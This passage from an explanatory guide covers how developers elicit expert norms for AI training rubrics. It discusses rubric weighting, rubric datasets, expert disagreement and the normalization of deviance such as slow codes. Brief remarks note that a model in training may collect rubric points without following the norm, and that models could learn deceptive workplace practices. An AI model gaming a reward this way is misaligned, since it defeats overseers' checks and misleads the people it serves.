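| **Score** | | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0 | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 |

The comparison recorded only that A is better. The rubric also identifies the reason, and a developer can read it and argue with it.

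The weights can give credit to a reply the firm would never allow. If a third response copies A but adds "you have a strong case", it scores (10 − 8) ÷ 10, or 0.2, because the points for kindness offset part of the penalty. A curt reply that refers the client to Ms. Chen and predicts a win comes to (3 − 8) ÷ 10, or −0.5, which the formula raises to 0. An even worse reply would also get 0, so the scores would not distinguish the two in training. For a rule with no exceptions, rejecting the response outright is safer than relying on a penalty. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses hard requirements of this kind alongside weighted criteria.

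Some rubrics reward the absence of a fault instead of penalizing the fault. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives a positive weight to "The response avoids misinformation." This can give credit to a reply that says almost nothing. If the paralegal's rubric gave 8 points for not predicting the result, the positive weights would add up to 18. A reply that said only "Please hold" would score 8 ÷ 18, or 0.44, and the kind reply that predicted the result would score 10 ÷ 18, or 0.56. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how models summarize medical evidence, guards against this by having the judge model score an empty answer. The judge must find that the answer meets none of the criteria.

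A yes-or-no criterion also treats leaving something out the same as getting it wrong. Response B, which doesn't mention a call today, would lose as many points for the call as a reply saying "Ms. Chen doesn't return calls about this", although that reply does more harm. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) give 1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. This change raised their model's score from 32.7 to 36.4 on the hardest questions in HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. They trained each version only once, so part of the gain may be luck.

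### When the lawyer is in court

The exception the paralegal mentioned makes a good boundary case. The client calls in the same state and asks the same question, but the request now adds that Ms. Chen is in trial all day and will be free at eight tomorrow morning. Response A now makes a promise that the firm will break, so paralegals who share the norm should prefer B, even though it is vague.

The rubric above still gives A 1.0 and B 0.6 because none of its criteria mentions the trial. To fix this, the developer can replace the third criterion with "Gives a definite time at which the lawyer can really call", worth 4 points, and add "Promises a call today", worth −6. A then scores (6 − 6) ÷ 10, or 0, and B still scores 0.6. A response saying that Ms. Chen is in court and will call at eight tomorrow scores 1.0.

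The comparisons for the ordinary day and the trial day use the same two responses, and only the lawyer's schedule differs. Training on both can teach a model to check the schedule. If it were trained only on the ordinary day, it might learn to promise every caller a call today. One exception probably won't be enough. For example, a client might cheerfully ask whether she'll win while rescheduling an appointment, and the developer would have to ask paralegals whether that also calls for interrupting Ms. Chen.

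Writing a separate rubric for each request takes a lot of expert time. Jia and colleagues argue that a fixed rubric "cannot anticipate which dimensions matter" in a particular comparison, and they have a judge model write the criteria. The judge first lists how two responses differ. It then writes weighted criteria about those differences and rates the responses against each other on every criterion, from −2 to 2. For A and B, it should find that only the timing of the call differs. But it still needs the norm that a broken promise is worse than a vague one. Such norms come from a written guide, which domain experts revise after reviewing the judge's mistakes. The experts therefore write fewer criteria, but they have to state the norm more generally.

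Gunjal and colleagues tried a simpler way to account for context. A judge model read all the criteria and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10, rather than adding up weights. This method produced the best results overall in their experiments, but nobody can see how the judge balanced one criterion against another.

### How developers built recent rubric datasets

Much of this work follows OpenAI's HealthBench (2025). OpenAI developed its 5,000 health conversations with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each grading criterion describes something a response should or should not do and carries positive or negative points. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the physicians' contributions took 11 months. It tried to reduce that effort by having two experts check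 a set of reusable criteria over several weeks.

HealthBench also has 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models classify the statements in these criteria as factual, procedural or normative. By majority vote, about 70% were normative. The three models agreed only moderately, and physicians often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion. Still, the result suggests that rubrics can include professional norms as well as medical facts.

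For *PRBench*, which covers law and finance, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals, who wrote questions based on their own work or on what clients ask them. About 30% of the questions are conversations of several turns with a model. For each question, the expert then wrote 10 to 30 criteria for the final response. To weight each criterion, the expert first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level. This is sensible, given how much trouble MYCIN's experts had choosing a number for each rule.

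In PRBench, a second expert reviewed and edited each task, and at the end independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. That is good evidence that the criteria are correct, but it doesn't show that they are complete. A reviewer who reads four sound criteria about a frightened client may approve them all without noticing that none mentions calling her back. The categories for legal criteria include accuracy, procedure, uncertainty and practical usefulness, but none specifically covers tone or the treatment of an anxious client. PRBench also requires criteria on which most readers would agree, which makes scoring more reliable but discourages experts from including a criterion such as "doesn't make the client feel foolish".

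Gunjal and colleagues used language models, rather than experts, to write the criteria for their main datasets, which contain about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. The models worked from a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the work between physicians and a model. They searched 103,575 requests from public preference datasets and kept 7,034 medical ones, each with two responses. Three physicians judged each pair, and the majority decided which response was better. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, then drafted criteria to explain the choice. One physician suggested corrections and another checked them, and the criteria went back for revision until both agreed. The two agreed in the first round for 75% of the requests, and no request took more than three rounds.

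| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 conversations | Physicians |
| PRBench, by Akyürek and colleagues | 1,100 tasks, 19,356 criteria | Lawyers and finance professionals |
| *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues | About 40,000 prompts | Language models |
| *ClinAlign*, by Lyu and colleagues | 7,034 comparisons | GPT-5.1, with revisions by physicians |

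None of these projects specifically recruited nurses, claims adjusters or paralegals. Everyone who wrote legal tasks for PRBench had an American law degree or a foreign equivalent, which excludes most paralegals. The finance writers needed a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. An experienced adjuster could have qualified, but the requirement doesn't ensure that any took part. Lyu and colleagues' 111 physicians came mostly from surgery and internal medicine. These datasets may contain what doctors expect of a medical answer or lawyers of a legal one, but they are poor sources for what nurses expect of each other.

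The time physicians spent on *ClinAlign* also suggests how much thought they gave each case. They worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80, or about five and a half minutes and $2.16 per comparison. If the total includes the three original judgments, the revision and the check, physicians spent about a minute on each task. In that time, a physician may notice a mistake in a draft but would hardly have time to recall a norm that the draft leaves out.

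### Expert answers, expert rubrics and model-written rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of using expert work. They trained small models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and used the physicians' rubrics to test them on 1,000 others.

| Training method | Test score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating by a judge model, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating by a judge model that also saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
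| Model-written rubrics, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Imitation came last, and Lyu and colleagues had a similar result in a pilot. They trained a small model on 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written with access to the rubrics and clinicians' ideal answers. The model's score on the 3,000 training questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but it showed no sustained improvement on 2,000 new questions. A demonstration does not show which of its features matter, so a model trained on Response A could as easily learn to mention depositions as to arrange a prompt call.

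This evidence against demonstrations has limits. A test that scores responses with rubrics favors models trained on similar rubrics. Both projects also used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models might learn more from the same examples.

The last two rows of the table suggest a procedure that takes little expert time, in which an expert writes one good answer and a model turns it into a rubric. For the paralegal's norm, this would work only if the model recognized "today" as essential rather than a detail.

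*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that it would. The paper uses 1,147 pairs of responses to requests about everyday questions, coding, science and safety. In many pairs, the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Human annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the responses. Judge models then tried to pick the response that people had preferred.

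| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Seven judge models were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly did not close the gap. The best automatic method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, and 68.7% of the criteria it wrote matched no human criterion. In *RubricRAG* (2026), models failed to reproduce the finer clinical criteria in physicians' rubrics, though they did better when shown rubrics for similar questions.

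In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, which resembles the anxious client's question, somebody asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards a response that assumes 3% and penalizes the one that asks. A model writing a rubric for "Are we going to win?" might similarly include "answers the client's question directly", which would reward the reply that breaks the written rule.

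The two studies are compatible because the model-written rubrics that did well in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment came from a reference answer, which already contained an expert's judgment about what to do, while the models in *RubricBench* saw only the request. Those models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may miss fewer criteria. But even a better model can't infer from the request alone a norm it has never encountered. Zhu and colleagues have several models write criteria independently and keep only those that all of them propose. This removes many errors, but it would also remove a norm that only one of the models knew.

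Judge models can misapply even a good rubric. When given human criteria, they still made systematic mistakes. One judge identified that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. A developer should therefore test whether the judge applies the criterion "Promises to ask the lawyer to call today" as paralegals do before using that judge for training.

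### Principles that cover many cases

Lyu and colleagues next tried to make the physicians' work reusable. They sorted the finished rubrics by the urgency of the situation, the kind of uncertainty involved, the user's expertise and the type of task. They then grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to summarize them in 119 principles. One principle, a norm of tone much like the paralegal's, recommends calm language and clear next steps for situations that could be serious. When a new question arrives, GPT-5.1 classifies it, retrieves an average of about 23 relevant principles and turns them into a rubric.

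They used each kind of rubric to train a small model, which scored 40.6% on HealthBench before training:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9% |
| Drafts after physicians' revisions | 51.0% |
| Rubrics from the principles, same questions | 51.1% |
| Rubrics from the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 52.9% |

The drafts gained 6.3 points, and the physicians' revisions added another 4.1. Replacing the revised rubrics with rubrics based on the principles did not reduce the gain on this measure, and it allowed the use of questions that no physician had reviewed.

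Principles are most useful for norms that recur. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, about 42% of the criteria apply to only one case. Many of these name a particular drug or laboratory threshold, which is medical knowledge rather than a norm. But the paralegal's exception for trials is just as specific, and someone grouping hundreds of criteria could easily merge it into "respond promptly to anxious clients". The model would then have to decide what "promptly" means when the lawyer is in court. To prevent this, the developer can attach the original cases to each principle, including at least one where it doesn't apply.

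One of the 119 principles, on insurance and administrative questions, recommends distinguishing what the law requires from what is common practice in the industry. This is good advice, but the physicians who refined it are not the right people to say what is common practice among claims adjusters.

### Reasoning taken from conversation

A demonstration can also include the expert's reasoning, so the model has a chance to learn why the call must come today. One way to collect this reasoning is the BC Protocol, in which a knowledge engineer questions an expert aloud. In the small experiment by Zou and Xu, judge models rated reasoning from such conversations as far more natural than the same expert's solo writing, though less dense in information.

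Zou and Xu deliberately kept hesitation, trial and error, and self-correction when they edited the recordings, and the judges had instructions to reward these features. The large difference is therefore partly a result of how they defined naturalness. Conversation and solo writing scored almost the same, 2.85 and 2.88 out of 5, on making unstated assumptions explicit, which is the main reason to question an expert. Zou and Xu did not train a model on the samples, so the experiment can't show which kind is better for training.

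Conversation was at least quick, with about three hours of talk producing 20 samples, or nine minutes each. The paralegal remarked that by tomorrow the client will have "decided we're hiding something," a reason she might leave out of a polished model answer. A developer could use the conversation to find that reason, write it up in a sentence or two without her hesitations, which the model doesn't need to learn, and ask her to correct the result.

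### Why criteria change once experts see responses

Paralegals who approve the four criteria may want to change them after reading what a model writes. Suppose it replies, "Ms. Chen will call you today to put your mind at rest." This implies that the lawyer has good news, although it makes no explicit prediction. A paralegal probably wouldn't have thought to forbid it, but may object as soon as she reads it. The developer then has to add a criterion, such as "Implies that the lawyer's answer will be reassuring", with a weight of −5.

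Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed people changing their criteria as they graded responses, and called this criteria drift. Nine people who build products with language models used a tool that suggested criteria, collected their grades and generated automatic checks. Most of them worked on a task in which a model picked out names from 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad response, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first rejected any response that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns.

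One participant gave a response a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Another said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The participants were software practitioners doing a fairly mechanical task, so the study doesn't show how often nurses or paralegals would change their minds. But people are likely to change their minds more about unwritten norms, because experts recognize violations they could not have listed in advance.

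This conflicts with the procedure in *RubricBench*, whose annotators never saw the responses, so that they could not tailor the criteria to them. Both concerns are reasonable. An expert who sees no responses will overlook faults, while one who sees only a few may write criteria that fit nothing else. Developers can deal with both by letting experts revise criteria on one set of responses and then testing the criteria on another. For the paralegal's norm, the schedule might be:

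1. Three or more paralegals separately compare about 20 pairs of responses before anyone shows them a rubric. The requests include trial days and calm clients. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants also recommended looking at 20 examples first.
2. The developer drafts criteria from their reasons. The paralegals mark each one to keep, edit or delete, or say that they are unsure, as physicians do in the review planned for *EvidenceAgentBench*. They settle their differences in writing.
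3. They grade 20 new responses. Whenever somebody changes a criterion, the developer records which response prompted the change and has the paralegals regrade the earlier responses that it affects. They should feel free to reverse their own grades.
4. When a batch of 20 prompts no changes, the developer freezes the rubric and tests it on responses that nobody has used. Even then, up to about 14% of further responses could still prompt a change, at 95% confidence.
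5. Partway through training, the paralegals read a fresh sample. The model's responses will have changed by then, and it may have found ways to collect points without following the norm. If the criteria need revising, the developer gives the rubric a new version number and rescores the old responses, so that a change in the rubric doesn't look like a change in the model.

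## Handling disagreement and deciding which norms to teach

Paralegals comparing the same pairs of responses will sometimes choose differently, and a developer has to decide what the model should learn from the disagreement. Unanimous choices raise another problem, because everyone in a workplace can share a norm that would shock the patients or claimants it affects.

### Agreement beyond chance

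Suppose two nurses read descriptions of the same 100 surgical patients and say whether they would call the surgeon:

| | Second nurse would call | Second nurse would wait |
|---|---|---|
| First nurse would call | 5 | 10 |
| First nurse would wait | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 85 patients, which sounds good. But both nurses usually choose to wait, so they would often agree even if their answers had nothing to do with the patients. The first nurse would call about 15% of the time and the second about 10%. By chance alone, both would call in 0.15 × 0.10 of cases and both would wait in 0.85 × 0.90, which adds up to 0.78. Kappa, which Militello used to compare coders in her neonatal study, corrects for this:

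kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) = 0.32

The low figure reflects a real problem. Roughly 20 of the patients would get a call from at least one nurse, but the nurses agree on calling only five of them.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the developer had chosen patients so that each nurse called about half the time, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. A developer who deliberately collects difficult cases should therefore not compare the resulting kappa with one from ordinary cases, and should always publish the table as well. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), where clinicians rated how chatbots handle suicide risk, the reliability figures also varied partly because some ratings were much more common than others.

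Professionals often agree only moderately. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 50 clinicians sorted written cases into four triage levels. Two clinicians who read the same case agreed 63.1% of the time (kappa 0.50). The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports an early test in which pairs of clinicians gave matching ratings 48% of the time on how well a chatbot had detected suicide risk, and 36% of the time on whether it had acted appropriately.

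Experts can also accept a norm but disagree about when it applies. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), three clinicians practiced using the criteria in two sessions, then judged chatbots' conversations with teenagers. Their agreement was 0.55 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows any number of raters. They disagreed largely about whether a criterion applied. A developer should therefore ask "Does this norm apply here?" separately from "Did the response follow it?"

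### Completing the case

In the largest study of such disagreement, Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response in OpenAI's HealthBench conversations met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 pairs of response and criterion.

Differences in how strict the physicians were overall accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their judgments, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement. Another 15.8% came from some criteria being harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the individual case, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain it by medical specialty, topic or the wording of the criteria.

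They did find one useful clue. In a separate exercise, physicians had labeled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement, relative to none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1.00 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians can apparently agree on how to respond when medicine has no settled answer. When a fact about the patient is missing, each physician may fill it in differently, as nurses do when a vignette gives few details.

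The developer should add the missing details to a disputed case before averaging the votes. Suppose ten nurses read about a man who is "unusually quiet" two days after a bowel operation, with a warning score of 2, and split evenly on whether to call for help or wait. Asked what they pictured, most of those who would call describe a grey man staring at the wall, and most of the others describe a man dozing after a bad night. The developer writes both versions and collects new votes. Nine of the ten nurses would now call about the grey man, and one would call about the dozing man. The original votes would have taught a reward model that calling and waiting are equally good. The new votes would teach it to score calling higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for the grey man, and waiting higher by the same amount for the dozing man.

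The incomplete version is still worth keeping, because real users leave things out too. The best response may be to ask about the man's skin. Physicians disagreed most, at 30.0%, in the group of HealthBench cases about seeking context, so developers also have to elicit norms for when to ask before answering.

Completing cases won't remove most of the disagreement. The labels for uncertainty explained only about 3% of its variance, and conversations with missing context may also differ from the others in other ways. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the unexplained variance may come from physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If nurses still disagree about a completed case, the developer should show it to them again a few weeks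 later. Nurses who change their answers probably found the case a close call, while those who repeat them may have different standards.

### Three psychiatrists with different standards

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found differences of the second kind. Three psychiatrists practiced with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then each independently rated the same 360 chatbot responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The chatbots were responding to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders.

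Only about 27% of the variation in the experts' ratings reflected differences between the responses. The experts agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly the response conveyed the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2.

In interviews about their ratings, the psychiatrists explained that, in general, Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and C cared most about whether it suited the person's culture and stage of life. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave high marks only when the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, because it couldn't determine how isolated they were or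 whom else they might consult. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide than on attention deficit disorder, although developers most need clear guidance on suicide.

Three people are too few to show that psychiatry has three schools of thought, and they explained their ratings only afterward, so their explanations may be partly rationalization. But carelessness could hardly explain why someone gave 332 responses the same score.

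This result is compatible with the 2.4% in HealthBench, which measures only how strict each physician was on average. A physician who is demanding about one criterion and relaxed about another can have an ordinary average. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how physicians applied particular criteria accounted for about half of the 15.8% they had first attributed to the criteria themselves.

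Jafari and colleagues object to averaging because scores of 4 and 2 average to 3, a score neither psychiatrist believes is right. The objection is strongest when each side dislikes what the other wants. If A doesn't require the reminder but doesn't mind it either, a model can satisfy both A and C by always including it. But B might object if the reminder made the response so cold that the user closed the chat.

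Splitting "boundaries" into two criteria would make the dispute easier to handle. A and C would probably agree on whether a response reminds the user that it comes from an AI, and on whether it suggests professional help. They would still disagree about whether to require the reminder, but the developer could make that choice openly instead of averaging their scores.

### Four ways to combine judgments

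The right way to combine judgments depends on why the experts disagree.

| Method | Suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Occasional slips | One nurse in three overlooks the sentence about grey skin |
| Adjudication, in which experts discuss the case and settle on an answer | A fact or rule that somebody missed | One paralegal didn't notice that the lawyer was in trial |
| A separate model for each school or site | Customs that can reasonably differ | One ward phones the junior doctor first, another phones the surgeon |
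| Training on the distribution of judgments | Close calls and lasting disagreement | Adjusters split over whether to ask for a receipt for a child's bicycle |

Majority vote works well if a right answer exists and people make errors independently. If each of three nurses is right 80% of the time, the majority is right in about 90% of cases. But suppose 60% of a profession follows one norm, 40% follows another, and a new panel of three people votes on each case. The minority norm will win in about 35% of cases, so the training data will contain contradictory answers to similar cases, with nothing to show that two norms exist.

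Relying on majority choices can also hide disagreement. *PSI-Bench* (2026) tests software that imitates patients with depression. The mental health professionals in the study agreed only moderately with one another (kappas from 0.43 to 0.57), but on one task an automated method agreed with their majority choices at a kappa of 0.82. Publishing only the second figure would suggest that the professionals agreed with one another. The triage study avoided this problem by separating clear cases, which had one correct label, from borderline cases, in which it accepted either of two neighboring labels.

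**Adjudication** can quickly correct a misreading. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped the psychiatrists they studied, because one of them would have had to give up a defensible view of good care. Longer discussion might also produce conformity. A junior nurse may defer to a senior one, and the developer would record her deference as consensus. The experts should vote before they talk, and anyone who changes her vote should name the fact or argument that changed her mind. If she can't, the developer should keep both her original vote and her new one.

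**Separate models** preserve each ward's custom, but each model needs enough judgments from its ward, and a ward with a bad custom would get a model that follows it. A single model that receives the ward as an input can preserve the same customs with less data. Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose outlook matches the intended use, for example on a crisis line. They point out that this doesn't work for a general chatbot, because there is no way to tell in advance whether its next user will be curious or in danger.

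**Training on the distribution** means teaching the model to predict that, say, 60% of adjusters would ask for the bicycle receipt. The model must still decide whether to ask for it. If it asked at random 60% of the time, it would treat families in identical situations differently. A better use of the prediction is to refer close cases to a person, as Jafari and colleagues recommend. However, disagreement may be hard to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to identify disputed HealthBench cases using features such as response length. Their method ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing. A model trained on many judgments per case might do better, but the developer should test it before relying on it to refer cases.

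### When common practice is wrong

None of these methods can detect when all the experts are wrong, because if every nurse on a ward follows the same bad norm, the nurses will agree perfectly.

Slow codes are a good example. In a hospital, a "code" is an emergency attempt to restart a patient's heart and breathing. In a slow code, staff deliberately make a half-hearted attempt because they think a real one would be futile or cruel, and they don't record that they held back. *Ethical Considerations When Nurses Perform ‘Slow Codes’ at End of Life* reports interviews with intensive care nurses. They used the term for an attempt that looks fast but omits something essential, such as chest compressions, and sometimes the family did not know.

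*Slow Codes are symptomatic of ethically and legally inappropriate CPR policies* (McLennan, Bak and Knochel, 2025) explains how the practice arose. Doctors first used cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) selectively, on patients with reversible conditions. Hospitals then made it the default for everyone whose heart stopped, including people who were already dying. By the late 1960s many staff were holding back, and some hospitals marked patients' charts with purple dots or cryptic initials as a signal to do so. Hospitals introduced formal do-not-resuscitate orders in the 1970s, but many still require CPR for any patient without one. A nurse may therefore have to perform chest compressions on a dying patient because his family has refused the order. Only about 14% of patients who receive CPR in a hospital survive to leave it.

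Many clinicians accept slow codes. *The Use of Slow Codes and Medically Futile Codes in Practice* surveyed doctors, nurses and other staff at two Chicago institutions in 2020. Of the 237 who replied, 69% had cared for a patient who received a slow code, and 52% considered the practice ethical if resuscitation was medically futile. Only 31% of those invited took part, so the true shares could be quite different. In *Perceptions of slow codes by nurses working on internal medicine wards*, two-thirds of the nurses said slow codes happened on their unit, and 69% considered them ethical. A developer who asked these nurses for their norms and took a majority vote would teach a model to approve of slow codes.

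The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how a group can come to accept what its own rules forbid. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they investigated it and judged the risk acceptable. The next flights returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgment, and they gradually accepted worse damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers were following a standard that had shifted gradually and did not knowingly break rules.

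Slow codes fit this pattern imperfectly, because staff who hide what they are doing know that others would object. Underpayment of insurance claims can fit it better. Suppose an insurer's adjusters offer 5% less each year than they paid on similar claims the year before, and most claimants accept. After ten years the offers are 40% lower, before inflation, although no adjuster ever departed from her colleagues' practice by more than 5%. A new adjuster, or a model trained on the files, would learn that such a claim is worth the low figure.

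Some insurers have faced accusations of deliberate underpayment. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court described evidence that the insurer had a national scheme to meet financial goals by limiting payouts. The Court overturned a $145 million punitive award as excessive, partly because it punished State Farm for conduct outside Utah, where the case arose. One lawsuit doesn't show how common such schemes are.

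Asking practitioners whether a practice is normal cannot reveal that what counts as normal has changed. It helps to ask recent recruits what surprised them when they started and older colleagues whether people would have accepted the practice ten years ago.

### Whose norms count

Theorists of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend or value, disagree about whether a model should follow a community's norms as they are. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare instructions for an AI system to an employment contract. No contract can cover everything, because people can't foresee every situation and drafting costs money. Suppose a worker is hired to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that a court or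 her employer would blame her for breaking it, or that she would blame herself. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need to learn to predict which actions a community would punish, and to penalize those actions when choosing what to do.

This is a strong argument for eliciting unwritten norms. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a robot to be able to read a community's norms "whatever its content", and on some wards colleagues might disapprove of a nurse who made a full effort to resuscitate a dying man. Their theory can partly address this problem, since the community that completes a contract includes courts and the public as well as coworkers. A family that discovered a slow code might well sue. The theory doesn't specify whose disapproval should count when a ward and a family disagree.

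*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system with a particular role should follow the standards appropriate to that role instead of anybody's preferences. On this view, a nurse's choice between two responses is evidence of what good nursing requires, so a developer should ask her which response a good nurse would give, not which one she likes. The paper also warns that a majority vote does harm when most annotators are insensitive to a problem. Its remedies include giving more weight to the people a decision affects most, and sometimes giving them a veto.

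Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want systems that affect many people to follow standards that all those people negotiate, or at least could not reasonably reject. Because real negotiations may fail, they allow developers to work out what people would agree to instead. But a developer could then imagine an agreement that suits its customers, so a company that supplies AI to an insurer should have to ask actual claimants what they would accept.

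*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a method for eliciting and ranking values. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans, each about how an AI system should answer one of three contentious questions, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It pressed them to say what they would pay attention to in that situation, and recorded this as a value. Other participants then read short stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. The approved moves link the values into a "moral graph", in which a value ranks highly if many links lead to it, directly or through other values.

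In the survey that followed, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. Women who had considered an abortion most often contributed a value called "Informed Autonomy", which rose in the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had given these women extra weight. It would have slipped slightly under simple voting. This is encouraging for professions because it suggests that outsiders can recognize the wisdom of people with experience. But this is one value on one question, and a language model wrote the stories, which may have made some moves sound wise. Klingefjord and colleagues also expect their method to struggle when one side must lose. It might help nurses and families decide how to talk about a dying patient, but it is less likely to help an insurer and a claimant agree on a payment.

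One objection is that professionals should not set norms alone for patients, claimants and clients. Jafari and colleagues raise this objection about their own study, noting that patients, caregivers and peer support workers may have different standards from psychiatrists. The objection is strongest when a norm saves the profession trouble or money but leaves someone else worse off.

Defenders of professional norms can reply that laypeople don't know the work, and that their opinions may not be stricter anyway. In *Public preferences regarding slow codes in critical care* (Sprengholz, 2024), 451 Americans read about a dying man and chose between a slow code and no resuscitation. When his family had asked for everything possible, 69% chose the slow code, compared with 59% when the story didn't mention the family's wishes. However, these participants could not choose full resuscitation, which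 another group had rated as the most ethical option. They also read that a slow code "honors the family's wishes", but not that the family might be deceived. The survey therefore shows that people sympathize with the compromise, but not that they would accept being misled.

Consulting more groups will produce more disagreement, as Jafari and colleagues concede. A developer can limit this by asking each group different questions. Nurses can say what the norm is, when it applies and what would go wrong without it. Patients and families can say whether they accept being treated that way, without having to judge every training example.

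### Four tests for a norm

A developer can put a norm through four tests before training a model on it. Someone from outside the workplace should run them, since people who have grown used to a practice will sincerely defend it.

1. **Law.** Ask a lawyer whether following the norm would ever break a law, a contract or a binding policy. If so, narrow the norm or reject it.
2. **Professional code.** Check the profession's published ethics. A code can be out of date, but a developer should not overrule it on the strength of a few interviews.
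3. **Those affected.** Describe the norm to the people who would bear its costs, including whatever practitioners would rather not mention, and ask whether they could accept it. A serious objection should block the norm even if most people approve.
4. **Open defense.** Ask practitioners whether they would explain the norm to the person it affects, and whether it would still work if that person knew about it.

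The paralegal's norm about doubtful witnesses and the slow code both keep something out of a file, but they fare very differently.

| Test | Telling the lawyer in person that a witness seems dishonest | Slow code |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Passes, if conflicting facts still go in the memo | Breaks the policy of any hospital that requires full CPR without an order against it |
| Professional code | Passes: American lawyers may refuse to present evidence they reasonably believe is false, so the lawyer needs to know | Fails: the American College of Physicians' ethics manual forbids it as deceptive |
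| Those affected | Clients on both sides benefit from the same privacy | Unclear: many people sympathize, but nobody has asked them about the deception |
| Open defense | Passes: a firm could print the norm in its handbook | Fails: the family has to believe that the attempt is real |

The other side in the accident case may dislike the paralegal's norm, but its lawyers can question the witness themselves and keep their own impressions private too. The family in the hospital can't check what the staff did.

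Some ethicists would dispute the second verdict. In *Should the “Slow Code” Be Resuscitated?*, Lantos and Meadow quote the ethics manual but still argue that a slow code can be defensible when CPR is unlikely to work. GeriPal's *Rethinking Slow Codes* quotes two other ethicists who say that firm moral positions come easily in "the cheap seats of academic journals". These are good reasons not to condemn the nurse, but weaker reasons to train a model on the practice, because a model could repeat the deception in thousands of hospitals where nobody knows the patient.

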